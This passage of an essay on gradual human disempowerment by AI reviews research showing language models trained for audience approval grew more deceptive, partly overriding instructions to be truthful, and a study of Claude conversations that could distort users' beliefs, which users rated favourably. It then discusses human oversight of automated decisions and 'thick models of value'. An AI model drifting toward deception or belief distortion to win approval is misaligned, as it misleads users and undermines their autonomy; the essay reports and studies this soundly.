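Results worsened in nine of the ten comparisons, but most of the changes were small. El and Zou's best-known figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, is an increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent for Qwen. Their summary also reports a 6.3 per cent gain in sales alongside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but in their results these figures come from two different ways of training Llama. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation, so posts can gain popularity without becoming more deceptive.

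The audience was artificial, although El and Zou tested one sales model on real people, who preferred its new descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. The experiment included no rival firm that could force anyone to act, so it shows the effect of training for approval more than the effect of competition. Still, the reward partly overrode an explicit instruction to be truthful.

Real users may reward some harmful answers too. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to study 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could lead a person to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways they might later regret. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might badly distort someone's view of reality, appeared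 in 0.076 per cent of conversations (about 1 in 1,300). Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1 per cent of those about software.

In a separate set of user-rated conversations, people approved of these answers more often than of answers in general. This matters for the argument about disempowerment because consumer choice, which is supposed to be one way people restrain companies, can't do so when customers prefer the product that harms them. The ratings also make Jedlička's expectation of resistance less certain, since people seldom organise against something they like.

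The study concerns individuals and mostly measures potential harm, so it provides little direct evidence about institutions. It does suggest a possible link between the two. Teams of people and AI will probably compete with people before AI does so on its own. If such a team works faster but its members let the AI make their judgements, it may win contracts with work that reflects human values less. The study did not measure this in a real organisation. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud helped write both the study and *Gradual Disempowerment*.

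### Rules for institutions that use AI

If the danger comes from removing people who could object, the simplest remedy is to require a named person to answer for each important decision. That requirement could prevent the kind of unaccountability behind Robodebt. European data protection law already gives people a qualified right not to be subject to decisions made solely by a machine.

The officer who signs a decision may not have made it. An officer who has to approve 400 automated decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and will usually accept what the system recommends. Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight required. The officer then takes the blame for a system she didn't choose and can't correct. Her responsibility is real only if she has time to read the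 file, the power to overrule the system and protection when she uses that power. A minister or agency head could also answer for the decision to adopt the system, since most of the choice is made at that point.

Kulveit and colleagues recommend broader measures. Governments could track how much of the economy's income goes to AI and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They could tax AI revenue, use the proceeds to support human work in important fields, and forbid AI from making certain decisions alone. Kulveit and colleagues regard such limits mainly as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a limit the more profit it costs them. A country that adopts strict limits may also fall behind one that doesn't. The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to overcome a similar problem, but inspectors can detect a banned gas in the air far more easily than a manager's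 unthinking reliance on software.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes redesigning AI systems and institutions together. It begins with how a person's wishes change as they pass through an organisation. Someone joins a social network for meaningful connection. The software records how long she scrolls, the company counts daily users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Even if everyone faithfully pursues their own metric, her original wish is lost by the end.

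Edelman and colleagues blame this partly on the way engineers and economists represent what people want. A list of preferences records that someone chose to keep scrolling, but not whether she did so from friendship, boredom or addiction. A written instruction such as "be fair" can include reasons, but different readers may interpret it quite differently. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", structured descriptions that would separate lasting values from passing impulses, include shared values, and record why something matters. An assistant that used one might learn that a person who asks about health wants energy and enjoyment more than the longest possible life. A regulator might use one to judge a whole industry.

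Thick models address the proxy problem more directly than a rule about signatures does, and they resemble Habermas's demand that institutions consider reasons as well as choices. But Edelman and colleagues describe them as "still mostly theoretical" and say few working examples exist. Somebody would have to decide which wishes count as real values and which as addictions, and a company would have an obvious interest in the answer. A thick description is still a proxy, and once money depended on it, companies would learn to satisfy the description.

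Researchers need to test the proposal by giving one group of users a service built on such a model and a comparable group the ordinary version, then asking both groups a year later whether they are glad of how they spent their time. Even if the result is good, the problem of the two paint firms will remain. If people scroll less on the better service, it will earn less from advertising than its rivals, and its owners will be under pressure to change it back unless a law or customers' willingness to pay makes up the difference.
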